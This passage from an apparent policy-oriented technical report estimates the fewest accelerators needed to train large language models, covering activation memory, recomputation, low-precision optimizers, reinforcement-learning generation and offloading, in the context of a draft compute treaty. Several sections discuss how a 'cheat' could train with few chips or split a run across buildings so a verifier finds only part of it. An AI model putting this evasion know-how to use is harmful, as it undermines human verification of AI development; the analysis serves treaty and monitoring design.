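In the same breakdown, activations take up 131 GB per chip, almost twice as much as all the training state. The backward step uses the values that each layer received and computed in the forward step, so the chips store them until the backward step reaches that layer.

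Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for a standard model in 16-bit arithmetic:

bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s ÷ h)

Here s is the length of each text in tokens, b is the number of texts the chips process at once, and h is the layer's width, or how many numbers represent each token. The model's attention mechanism, which relates every token to the others, is divided into parallel units called heads, and a is the number of heads. Attention contributes 11 of the 34, the larger block of weights after it contributes 19, and the steps that rescale numbers between them contribute 4. The second term comes from comparing each token with every other, and it makes memory grow with the square of the text length.

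A trillion-parameter test model had 128 layers, a width of 25,600 and 160 heads. A single text of 2,048 tokens, only a few pages, produces 5.1 GB of activations per layer, or 658 GB in all.

The chips can store less of this data by recomputing some of it when it is needed. With full recomputation, they save only the input to each layer and run that layer forward again during the backward step to recover the rest. Selective recomputation repeats only the operations that produce a lot of data for little arithmetic, mainly the comparisons between tokens.

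| Method | Bytes per layer | Activations for one 2,048-token text | Extra time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save everything | sbh(34 + 5as/h) | 658 GB | none |
| Selective recomputation | 34sbh | 228 GB | about 2% |
| Full recomputation | 2sbh | 13 GB | about 36% |

Full recomputation cuts activation memory by a factor of nearly fifty. In theory it adds a third to the arithmetic, since the chips do eight operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six. The 2% for selective recomputation also reflects a better way of dividing activations among the chips, which Korthikanti's team introduced at the same time.

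Newer software has made part of this saving routine. Fujii's team assumes the use of FlashAttention, a widely used program that recomputes comparisons instead of storing the full set. This removes the squared term, so activation memory grows only in proportion to text length.

A larger batch does not have to take much more memory, because the chips can process it in pieces. Megatron-Turing's batches contained 1,920 texts. Even with full recomputation, processing them all at once would have produced 16.9 TB of activations. Smith's team had the chips process one text at a time, add up the gradients, and update the weights only after the last text. The chips could discard each text's activations once they had computed its gradients, so peak activation memory fell to 8.8 GB. Processing a batch in smaller pieces gives the same update but uses the chips less fully.

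### The count for a trillion parameters

*LLMBox* (Tang, Hu et al., 2024) gives a formula for the memory each chip needs under full sharding with recomputation. The first term, for training state, is the usual 16 bytes per parameter divided by the number of chips. The other terms, for activations and the model's predictions, depend on the model's shape and do not shrink as chips are added, because each chip works on its own text. They come to 15 GB for the trillion-parameter test model with one text of 2,048 tokens per chip. Each chip also needs another 10 or 11 GB to hold the largest weight matrix it has to assemble, along with its gradients. So about 26 GB of each chip's memory is unavailable for training state.

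The table shows the minimum with no allowance for activations, with a flat 30% of memory set aside, and with 26 GB set aside.

| Chip | HBM (GB) | Training state alone | 30% set aside | 26 GB set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, smaller version | 40 | 400 | 572 | 1,143 |
| A100, larger version, or H100 | 80 | 200 | 286 | 297 |
| H200 | 141 | 114 | 163 | 140 |
| B200 | 192 | 84 | 120 | 97 |
| B300 or Rubin | 288 | 56 | 80 | 62 |

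The first two counts fall in proportion to memory per chip, but the last falls much faster. A 288 GB chip has about seven times the memory of the first A100, but the last count drops by a factor of 18, because 26 GB is most of the A100's memory and only about a tenth of the larger chip's. Someone who wants to use few chips therefore gains more from growth in memory per chip than simple division suggests.

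Training also loses some memory to temporary buffers and to free space that breaks up into pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari's team saw runs fail with over 30% of memory still free. Fujii's team ran 454 configurations on A100s and H100s and found that training never ran out of memory when the estimate for state and activations was below 80% of capacity. Some runs above 80% also worked. On a 288 GB chip, a 20% margin plus the 26 GB comes to 84 GB, or 29% of capacity, so the flat 30% is about right. On an 80 GB chip, the same two items take over half the memory and raise the count to 422, which is close to the 512 A100s of that size on which Korthikanti's team ran its trillion-parameter model.

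In *ZeRO-Infinity*, Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021) gave a higher, much-quoted estimate that fitting a trillion parameters takes "over 512 GPUs". They meant V100s, the generation before the A100, with 32 GB each, and they counted 20 bytes per parameter, or 20 TB in total. The same 20 TB would fit in 250 chips of 80 GB or 70 of 288 GB. For a setup with tensor and pipeline parallelism, they gave 800 V100s or 320 of the 80 GB A100s, which covers the training state and everything else that must fit in memory. Both come to 25.6 TB, the capacity of 89 Rubins. An estimate in chips goes out of date with every generation, so a treaty or monitoring plan would do better to start from terabytes.

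The uncertainty over Rubin Ultra's memory makes a large difference to the chip count. With 30% of memory set aside, the run would fit in 23 packages of the version Nvidia announced, which has about 1,024 GB per package, but would need 120 packages of the smallest version reportedly under test. The 23 packages would contain 92 logic dies, and the 120 would contain 240.

### Smaller number formats and optimizers

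Eighty chips of 288 GB is a reasonable baseline for estimating how much a determined developer could save. The table changes one item at a time and keeps the 30% allowance.

| Change | Bytes per parameter | Chips of 288 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit and 32-bit copies of the gradients | 20 | 100 |
| Standard recipe | 16 | 80 |
| 8-bit working weights | 15 | 75 |
| 4-bit working weights | 14.5 | 72 |
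| Adam's averages in 16 bits | 12 | 60 |
| Muon optimizer, with its one average in 32 bits | 12 | 60 |
| Adam's averages in 8 bits | 10 | 50 |
| No averages at all | 8 | 40 |

Training in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic is done mainly for speed and lowers the memory minimum only a little. It shrinks the working copy of the weights, which takes up 2 of the 16 bytes per parameter, but not the 32-bit master copy. It also shrinks activations somewhat. In Nvidia's breakdown for DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit training saves only about 16 GB of the 131 GB, because many of the stored values need higher precision or are of a kind the format doesn't cover.

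Training in 4-bit precision seems to reduce quality only slightly, at least for models far below a trillion parameters. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports on a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens in its 4-bit format, NVFP4. The model's error stayed close to that of an 8-bit version throughout, and its test scores were about the same. Switching to a higher-precision format near the end narrowed the remaining gap. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several 4-bit recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, using up to a trillion tokens. It finds that selected layers have to stay in higher precision for the model to match 16-bit training at scale. A real 4-bit run would therefore save slightly less than the table shows.

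Adam's averages are a better target, since they take up half the training state. Storing them in 16 bits saves 20 of the 80 chips, and developers already do this in large runs. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 16-bit averages in the training of a mixture-of-experts model with 688 billion parameters. Its developers used some of the saved memory to keep gradients in 32 bits for numerical stability. With an 8-bit working copy, the total is about 13 bytes per parameter. Nvidia's engineers also hold that the averages can be stored at lower precision without harming training. An 8-bit version of Adam gives each small block of values its own scale, so that one byte per value is enough. The A.X K2 run used 16-bit averages, so it isn't evidence that the 8-bit version works at that size.

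Muon, a newer optimizer, needs only one running average. It works on each weight matrix as a whole, evening out the update so that a few strong directions do not dominate. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has used it on a trillion-parameter model, so it works at this scale. However, Muon needs complete matrices, and full sharding splits them across chips. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on a cheaper relative of Muon, attributes Moonshot's success to a lucky combination of circumstances. The model had many small experts, so most matrices were small. Spreading experts and layers over different chips distributed Muon's work with little extra communication. The software of the time also happened to divide the optimizer's records in a way that left most matrices whole, which later releases no longer do. Muon would slow training more for a developer with a dense model or a different setup.

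Low-rank methods try to remove most of the optimizer's records. GaLore, the best known, compresses each gradient matrix into a much smaller one and keeps Adam's averages only for the smaller matrix. *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cuts the averages from 5.0 GB to 1.5 GB for a model with a billion parameters. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, rises only from 15.56 to 15.64.

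On a 7-billion-parameter model, though, GaLore reduced total memory by just 5%, from 78.9 GB to 75.3 GB. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Memory Efficient Randomized Subspace Optimization Method for Training Large Language Models* that GaLore still computes full gradients, so it has to save full activations, which take up most of the memory when batches are large. Their method trains the model within one small, randomly chosen set of directions at a time, which shrinks gradients and activations too. It reduced total memory to 54.8 GB and took 64 hours, compared with 216 for Adam. Its perplexity was 15.99, against 15.43 for Adam.

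That comparison is not quite even, because Adam used batches of 8, for lack of memory, while the other two methods used batches of 16. Those two methods therefore used twice as much text for the same number of updates and still did worse. Their memory savings are also larger than they look, since larger batches need more memory. The model was also about 140 times smaller than the one in the example. Low-rank training might be acceptable to someone very short of memory, but the evidence that it can produce a leading model is weak.

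Even if Adam's averages took no space, the weights and gradients would still need 8 bytes per parameter, or 40 chips. Combining 8-bit working weights with 8-bit averages gives 9 bytes per parameter, or 45 chips. A capable developer could thus roughly halve the standard count without changing the model or moving anything out of HBM.

### Long texts

Modern models handle texts of 100,000 tokens or more, and activations grow with text length. For the trillion-parameter test model, one text of 131,072 tokens produces about 860 GB of activations even with full recomputation. No single chip can hold that much, but engineers can split the text across a group of chips, which is called context parallelism. The 860 GB is only about 5% of the size of the whole cluster's training state.

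Long texts therefore don't have to raise the minimum much, as long as the chips process few of them at once and recompute nearly everything. Training this way takes longer. Chips that share a text have to exchange data in every layer, because its tokens refer to one another. Context parallelism also does not reduce the weights and gradients each chip holds, as Fujii's team points out, so it has to be combined with other ways of dividing the model.

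A.X K2's developers took a similar approach, using full recomputation throughout and training on long texts in separate stages. Two chips shared each text of 32,000 tokens and eight shared each text of 128,000, so each chip handled 16,000 tokens in both cases.

### The size of the model

The total number of parameters affects the memory needed more than any change of format does. In a mixture-of-experts model, that total includes the parameters that are inactive for a given token. Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, uses 32 billion parameters for each token but still has 16 TB of state under the standard recipe. Its successor, Kimi K3, has about 2.8 trillion parameters and sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, according to *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026). At 16 bytes per parameter, that is 45 TB, or 223 chips of 288 GB with the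 usual allowance.

A developer who is short of memory can train a dense model instead of a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for each token, and its training state needs 55 chips with 288 GB each. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would need only three of these chips and about the same arithmetic per token, but it would be a worse model. Nvidia's report puts the training costs of recent mixture-of-experts models at around a tenth of those of dense models of equal quality. A cheat who saves memory this way must accept the lower quality or use far more computing to make up for it.

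Memory hardly limits the training of small models. Qwen3-8B is already over the draft treaty's limit, but its training state is only 128 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, which fits in a single B200 with 30% of the chip's memory to spare. Large runs also tend to use far more chips than they need for memory. A.X K2's training state of about 9 TB would fit in 67 B200s with the same allowance, but its developers used 512, and the main part of the training still took about 70 days.

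## Why speed usually sets a higher minimum than memory

A single B200 has enough memory to train Qwen3-8B, but running continuously at 40% of its rated speed, it would take about 60 years to finish. For most models, finishing training while the result is still useful takes far more chips than the minimum needed to fit the run in memory.

### The compute minimum

The fewest chips that can finish a run by a deadline is:

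chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × time)

The part in parentheses is the useful arithmetic that one chip does before the deadline.

In a summary from July 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known training run, that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A B200 in an ordinary eight-chip server does 2.25 PFLOP/s of dense 16-bit arithmetic, according to the specification table of Exxact, a company that sells such servers. Over 100 days at 40% utilization, that comes to 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip, so a run of Grok 4's size would need about 64,000 B200s. The training state of a trillion-parameter model fits in 84. (Nvidia lists only 180 GB per chip for these servers, not the full 192 GB, which would make it 89.)

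Developers have the most freedom in choosing how long to train. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and thinks runs could stop getting longer after 2027. If that happens, developers would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

Utilization is harder to change, and 40% seems a fair assumption for a well-run cluster. Meta reached 38% to 43% on up to 16,384 H100s when it trained the largest Llama 3 model. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, attributes the losses to slow machines, uneven loads, pauses to save progress and chips that slow down when hot. It also describes a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips with a utilization of 46.2%, although the chips were doing arithmetic at 57.8% of their peak rate. Part of the difference was recomputation, which does not count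 as useful work. Recomputing all activations to save memory would reduce utilization from 40% to 30%, so the run would take a third longer.

Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's rated speed, but not the speed that developers get. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that DeepSeek-V3 trained in 8-bit at 368 trillion FLOP per second on each H100, 1,048 trillion on each chip of a GB200 rack (the rack version of the B200) and 1,233 trillion on each chip of a GB300 rack. Those speeds are 19% to 25% of the chips' 8-bit ratings, or 37% to 49% of their 16-bit ratings. The usual assumption of 40% of the 16-bit rating is therefore also reasonable for a mixture-of-experts model trained in 8-bit.

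### The run length at which the two minimums meet

Lengthening a run lowers the compute minimum and leaves the memory minimum where it was. They are equal when:

run length = total FLOP × memory per chip ÷ (bytes per parameter × total parameters × peak speed × utilization)

This is how long training would take on the smallest set of chips that can hold the model. Speed sets the chip count if the developer's deadline is sooner than this, and memory sets it if the deadline is later.

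A dense trillion-parameter model makes a good first case, once it has a quantity of text to train on. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports on more than 400 models of different sizes. It concludes that a developer with more computing power should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. The resulting rule of thumb, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is about 20 tokens per parameter. A trillion parameters then call for 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On B200s, the minimums meet at:

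1.2 × 10²⁶ × 192 × 10⁹ ÷ (16 × 10¹² × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.6 × 10⁹ seconds

That is about 50 years, so for any realistic deadline speed sets the higher minimum by a wide margin.

The result is very different for DeepSeek-V3, where the minimum chip counts set by speed and memory are equal if training takes about two years. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. (Nvidia's figure of 685 billion includes an extra module for predicting further tokens.) The usual formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the run.

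Writing out the total FLOP as 6 × active parameters × tokens shows where the difference comes from:

run length = (6 × tokens ÷ bytes per parameter) × (active ÷ total parameters) × (memory per chip ÷ useful speed per chip)

The active share is 100% for a dense model and 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3, whose inactive parameters take up memory without adding arithmetic. This difference alone shortens the run length at which the two minimums meet by a factor of 18. Kimi K2 has an even smaller active share, 3.2%. If Moonshot had trained it on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, the minimums would meet at a run length of about 1.2 years.

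More training text has the opposite effect, since training a small model for longer takes a great deal of arithmetic but very little memory. Developers often go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter because such a model is cheaper to use afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

The last term in the formula depends only on the hardware. More memory per chip makes the meeting point later, because fewer chips can hold the model and each has to do more of the work, while faster logic makes it earlier. Since the larger A100, speed has grown faster than memory capacity, so the meeting point for DeepSeek-V3 has fallen from about six years on that chip to under two on Rubin.

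The table applies the formulas to five runs on B200s. It includes only training state, at 16 bytes per parameter. The results are calculations rather than published figures.

| Model | Total FLOP | B200s to hold it | B200s to train it in 100 days | Minimums meet at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 84 | about 15,400 | 51 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B, dense | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 34 | about 4,900 | 40 years |
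| 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion active, 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | 84 | about 770 | 2.5 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 56 | about 420 | 2.1 years |
| 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion active, 3.3 trillion tokens | 10²⁴ | 84 | about 130 | 5 months |

Two years is also about the longest training run that Parshall considers worth starting under a treaty that slows progress. A patient cheat could therefore train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on close to the minimum number of chips needed for memory. Allowing 30% of memory for activations and waste raises that minimum from 56 to 80 B200s. The extra chips shorten the run, but full recomputation lengthens it by almost as much, so it would still take about two years. At today's pace of progress, the longest run worth starting is four and a half months, and training the same model in that time would take about 310 B200s.

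The last row, a very sparse model trained on relatively little text, is exactly at the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and needs only 1.5 times as many chips for speed as for memory. Below that limit, memory can become the larger constraint. For example, someone could take Kimi K2, whose weights Moonshot has published, and train it on about 52 billion more tokens with 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty's monitoring begins. Two B200s could do the arithmetic in 100 days, but it takes 84 to hold the training state, and those 84 would finish in about 37 hours. More memory per chip therefore directly helps someone who modifies a large existing model in this way, but is of almost no help in training a leading model from scratch.

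### Two clusters compared with their memory minimums

In the table below, the figures for chips used come from the developers' technical reports. The other columns are calculated from those reports' figures, using the standard 16 bytes per parameter.

| Run | Chips used | Chips to hold the training state | Ratio | Run length on the smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 81 | 202 | 37 years |
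| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 135 | 15 | 2.3 years |

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, says that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and ran, for most of the text, at 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip. Meta's engineers cut each layer into eight strips and divided the layers into 16 stages, so 128 chips processed one text together. They ran 128 of these groups in parallel. A single group would have needed more than 23 years to do the same work, so Meta added the other 127 for speed. Meta also had enough memory to train on texts of 8,192 tokens without recomputing activations, which a developer near the memory minimum could hardly do.

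DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. It has the same 80 GB of memory but slower links between chips. The main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on the whole cluster. Like Meta, DeepSeek used some extra memory to train faster. Its schedule for passing work between pipeline stages keeps two copies of the parameters so that chips spend less time idle.

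The cluster's size also depended on how many chips DeepSeek could get. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the number to just over two thousand.

Zhao's team also gives figures that can be used to check the 40% assumption. They put the training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole run. This is slightly more than the usual formula gives, probably because it includes the comparisons between tokens. Dividing by the chip-hours gives 386 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 39% of the H800's 16-bit rating. By the same count, Llama 3.1 405B takes 2,448 billion FLOP per token, nearly ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3, although its training state is 40% smaller. These two differences explain most of the gap between the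 models' ratios.

Both companies wanted their models within a few months, so neither cluster shows the fewest chips a developer could use. A cheat with fewer chips could wait longer. But Meta could not have finished its run in a useful time on 81 chips, however much more memory each chip had.

### How bandwidth affects utilization

A chip can reach 40% utilization only if data gets to its processor fast enough. Whether it does depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip does for each byte it moves to or from HBM. A chip's balance point is its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits performance when the intensity is below that point, and the processor's peak speed limits it above.

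Nvidia's figures for the H100 give a balance point of about 295 FLOP per byte in 16-bit arithmetic. The A100's was about 150. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the H100 improved on the A100 in both speed and bandwidth, but more in speed, so bandwidth limits a wider range of work on the newer chip. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates 214 for the H100 NVL, a variant with slower logic and faster memory, and *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) uses 292 for the B200. Rubin's balance point is about 208, even after Nvidia lowered its bandwidth.

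A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and using it to process one token takes two operations. The chip therefore does one operation per byte if it reads the weight for a single token, and 300 if it uses the same reading for 300 tokens. An H100's balance point is about 300 operations per byte, so it works at full speed only when about 300 tokens share each reading of the weights.

Pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, meets this condition easily. The text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, express the same condition through the size of the matrices. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N one takes M × K × N multiply-and-add steps, while the chip has to move at least MK + KN + MN numbers. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do 299 such steps for every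 byte it moves. Its logic therefore stays busy if:

1/M + 1/N + 1/K ≤ 1/299

For square matrices, that means at least 896 numbers on each side. The largest weight matrices in Llama 3.1 405B measure 16,384 by 53,248, so engineers can cut them into many strips before the pieces become too small.

A mixture-of-experts model needs larger batches, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. In each layer, DeepSeek-V3 sends a token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. A batch therefore has to be 32 times as large, about 9,600 tokens, for each of the 256 experts to get 300 on average. Training batches are still far larger than this, at millions of tokens, although the margin is smaller for very sparse models. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for AI, observes that growing sparsity is pushing even the processing of existing text towards the bandwidth limit.

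### Why generating text is slow

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. When it writes a single text, the chips have to read every active weight again for each new token. The highest possible speed is:

tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

DeepSeek-V3's active weights take up 37 GB in an 8-bit format. The H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s therefore allows about 90 tokens per second, and the B200's 8 TB/s allows about 216. The H100's logic could process more than 13,000 tokens per second, so more than 99% of its processing capacity goes unused.

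These per-chip ceilings ignore that the whole model takes up 671 GB and has to be spread over several chips. The chips can read their parts of the weights at the same time, which raises the ceiling, but they also have to exchange results. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with experts spread over separate servers, the network would limit DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens per second for each text. With the much faster links inside a 72-chip GB200 rack, the limit would be about 1,200, a figure they call purely theoretical.

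Measured speeds for a single text are well below what memory bandwidth allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tests three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. An H100 reached only 19% to 31% of that limit, while the L4, a cheaper chip with much slower memory, reached up to 81%. Presumably, other delays take up a larger share of each step when the chip reads the weights faster.

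Batching makes up for much of this, because the chips generate many texts at once and each reading of the weights serves all of them. DeepSeek's own service averages 1,850 generated tokens per second per H800, in groups of 144 chips, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). That is about 20 times the maximum speed for a single text.

But each text also needs its own cache of attention data about all its earlier tokens, which the chips read again for every new token. Zhao's team gives the cache's size as 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses it. A text of 16,000 tokens therefore needs about 8 GB with Llama and 1 GB with DeepSeek. An H100 could hold fewer than ten of these Llama caches even if it held nothing else. *WaveFront Decoding* finds that when texts don't share a cache, arithmetic intensity levels off as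 the batch grows. For the two models it examines, the balance point was 5 to 22 times the maximum intensity, so bandwidth limited generation at every batch size.

Memory capacity therefore affects speed here, unlike in pretraining. A chip with more HBM can hold more caches, so it can process more texts each time it reads the weights.

Software can also raise the number of tokens per reading. In DeepSeek-V3, a small extra module guesses the token after next, and the main model checks the guess while it produces the token after that. Between 80% and 90% of the guesses are right, and Zhao and colleagues report that this makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

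### Reinforcement learning

Generation speed matters for chip counts because training now includes a lot of generation. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, the model generates many attempts at a problem. A program or another model scores them, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. Each update changes the model, so the model then has to generate new attempts.

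In measurements from 2025 and 2026, generation took between half and nearly all of the time. The highest figures are in *History Rhymes* (2025), where it took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. When the limit was 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation uses up to 70% of resources at 16,000 tokens, and that one round of generation for a leading 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

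The lower figures come from much smaller models, so they are weak evidence about a leading developer's runs. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four training methods with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50% for a model of that size on four modest A40 chips. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists model size, task, response length and system design among the factors that change the share. Besides limited bandwidth, wide variation in response length also raises the share, because in a simple setup many chips sit idle until the longest response is complete.

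If generation takes a share g of the time, meeting a deadline takes 1 ÷ (1 − g) times as many chips as the updates alone would need. The factor is 2 at 50%, about 3.3 at 70% and about 11 at 91%. An estimate that counts only the arithmetic in the updates could therefore be far too low. Adding the arithmetic of generation and assuming 40% utilization for both would still give too low a number, because at DeepSeek's average of 1,850 tokens per second, an H800 does about 137 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 14% of its 16-bit rating.

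As a rough estimate from DeepSeek's figures, generating a trillion tokens at that speed would take about 150,000 H800-hours. Pretraining on a trillion tokens took 180,000, although it involves about three times as much arithmetic. Over 100 days, generating the trillion tokens would occupy 63 H800s and training on them another 75, for a total of 138, almost the same as the 135 needed to hold the training state. A reinforcement-learning run would probably get somewhat lower throughput per chip than a public service, which always has new requests to fill gaps in its batches.

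This hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V3, because everything after pretraining and the long-text stages took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours. Developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, rely on reinforcement learning much more. This raises their compute minimum further above the memory minimum.

It may also make a hidden run easier to divide. Generation needs the weights and caches but no gradients or optimizer states, so an 8-bit copy of DeepSeek-V3 fits in the memory of nine H100s or four B200s, with little room to spare. In principle, many such small groups of chips could work in different buildings, receiving new weights periodically and sending back only text. A verifier looking for one large cluster might then find only the part of the run that updates the weights.

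Token generation complicates counts in H100-equivalents too. Rubin is about four times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic but has 5.7 times the memory bandwidth, so a count based on 16-bit speed understates what it can do in reinforcement learning. A count based on 8-bit speed, at which Rubin is nearly nine times as fast, would probably overstate it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a possible remedy, Jason Li's Inference Performance Index (November 2026), which combines FLOP per second with memory and communication between chips. A treaty that converts chips into H100-equivalents would have to specify which kind of work the conversion should reflect.

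### When adding chips stops helping

The compute minimum assumes that utilization doesn't change with the number of chips. In Meta's figures, however, utilization fell from 43% to 41% when the number of H100s rose from 8,192 to 16,384, because the engineers kept the total batch size the same and each group of chips had fewer texts to process.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled the scale at which such losses become serious. For a three-month run on H100s, they estimate that utilization begins to fall substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 40 times the size of Grok 4's run. By the formula for the compute minimum, a run of that size would need more than six million H100s. With so many chips, each gets such a small piece of every matrix that it spends more time moving data than computing. The network between servers is the tightest constraint in most of the cases they modeled.

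A second limit comes from delays that adding chips cannot remove. A model's layers have to run one after another, and so do its updates. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, including communication, and 100 layers that each need two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. One update then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. With 4 million tokens per update and 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest model that could finish training in three months on any number of H100s has about 440 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

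Both estimates are very sensitive to batch size, because the achievable total rises with the square of the number of tokens per update. Meta was already using 16 million tokens per update for Llama 3.1 405B. Four times that batch would allow up to 16 times the FLOP if the model had the same number of layers. But very large batches eventually stop helping, because the average gradient is already accurate enough, and nobody knows exactly how that point moves as models grow. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most favourable assumption, the first limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Faster links between servers would also raise the achievable total, and the 72-chip racks that Nvidia now sells are a step in that direction.

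The limits also rise with the square of the run's length. Cutting the run from three months to one would lower the first limit to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only four times the size of Grok 4's run. A state with a huge number of chips therefore could not finish a frontier run between inspections as quickly as dividing the run's compute by the chips' combined speed would suggest. A cheater with a few hundred chips and a year or two to train would be far below either limit.

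## Training with the model kept outside HBM

A developer can get below the memory minimum, which assumes that the whole training state sits in HBM, by offloading. This means keeping the training state in the server's ordinary memory, often 2 to 4 TB, and copying each part to an accelerator when it is needed. With offloading, a single H200 has run training updates on a model of about 120 billion parameters, whose state would fill 14 H200s by the standard count. Training a dense model of that size to completion on one chip would still take well over a century.

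### One update, step by step

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, describe a fairly simple version. Server memory holds the weights, gradients and Adam's averages for every layer. For each batch:

1. The server copies the first layer's weights into HBM. The accelerator runs the whole batch through that layer, discards the weights and moves on to the next layer.
2. Every few layers, the accelerator saves its results so far and discards the other activations.
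3. After the last layer, the accelerator works backward, one block of layers at a time. The server sends each block's weights again so that the accelerator can recompute the missing activations, and then once more, in reverse order, so that it can compute the gradients.
4. The accelerator sends each layer's gradients to server memory as soon as they are ready.
5. The CPU, the server's general-purpose processor, applies Adam's formula and stores the new weights.

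The CPU does the last step because Adam needs little arithmetic but a lot of data. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that, for the same efficiency, moving the optimizer's records to the accelerator and back would need a link four times as fast as moving weights and gradients does. The CPU is also fast enough. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CPU in Nvidia's GH200, which joins a CPU to an accelerator with the H100's logic, updated 8 billion parameters in 0.6 seconds. At that rate, 120 billion parameters would take about 9 seconds, and part of that can overlap with the accelerator's work on other layers.

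HBM then has to hold only a layer or two of weights, plus activations. Yuan's team tested this by increasing a model from 28 layers (7.6 billion parameters) to 180 (43 billion) while keeping the layer width the same. The HBM set aside for the model stayed at 3.83 GB throughout, and speed fell by a fifth. A model with wider layers needs more HBM because each layer is larger.

### When copying slows the chip down

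If the accelerator had to wait for each layer's weights, it would sit idle much of the time. Double buffering avoids most of the wait. The accelerator reserves two areas of HBM and computes with the weights in one while the next layer's weights arrive in the other. When Yuan's team switched double buffering off, speed fell from 266 to 183 trillion FLOP per second.

Double buffering hides the copying completely only if a layer takes at least as long to compute as the next one takes to copy. In the forward pass, with 16-bit weights:

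copying time = 2 × parameters in the layer ÷ link speed

computing time = 2 × parameters in the layer × tokens in the batch ÷ useful speed of the chip

The first 2 is bytes per parameter and the second is operations per parameter and token. The size of the layer cancels out, so the link stops being the limit when:

tokens in the batch ≥ useful speed ÷ link speed

The backward step does twice as much arithmetic for each copy of the weights, so the forward pass is the harder case.

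Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model that Yuan's team used, has 64 layers, each with about half a billion parameters, or 1 GB. The table compares an H200 on PCIe Gen4, a common server link, with a GH200. Both have the same logic, and the calculation assumes it runs at 40% of its rated 16-bit throughput.

| | H200 on an ordinary link | GH200 |
|---|---|---|
| Link speed in one direction | 26 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
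| Time to copy one layer | 38 milliseconds | 2.2 milliseconds |
| Time to compute it for 4,096 tokens | 10 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| Tokens needed to hide the copying | about 15,200 | about 880 |

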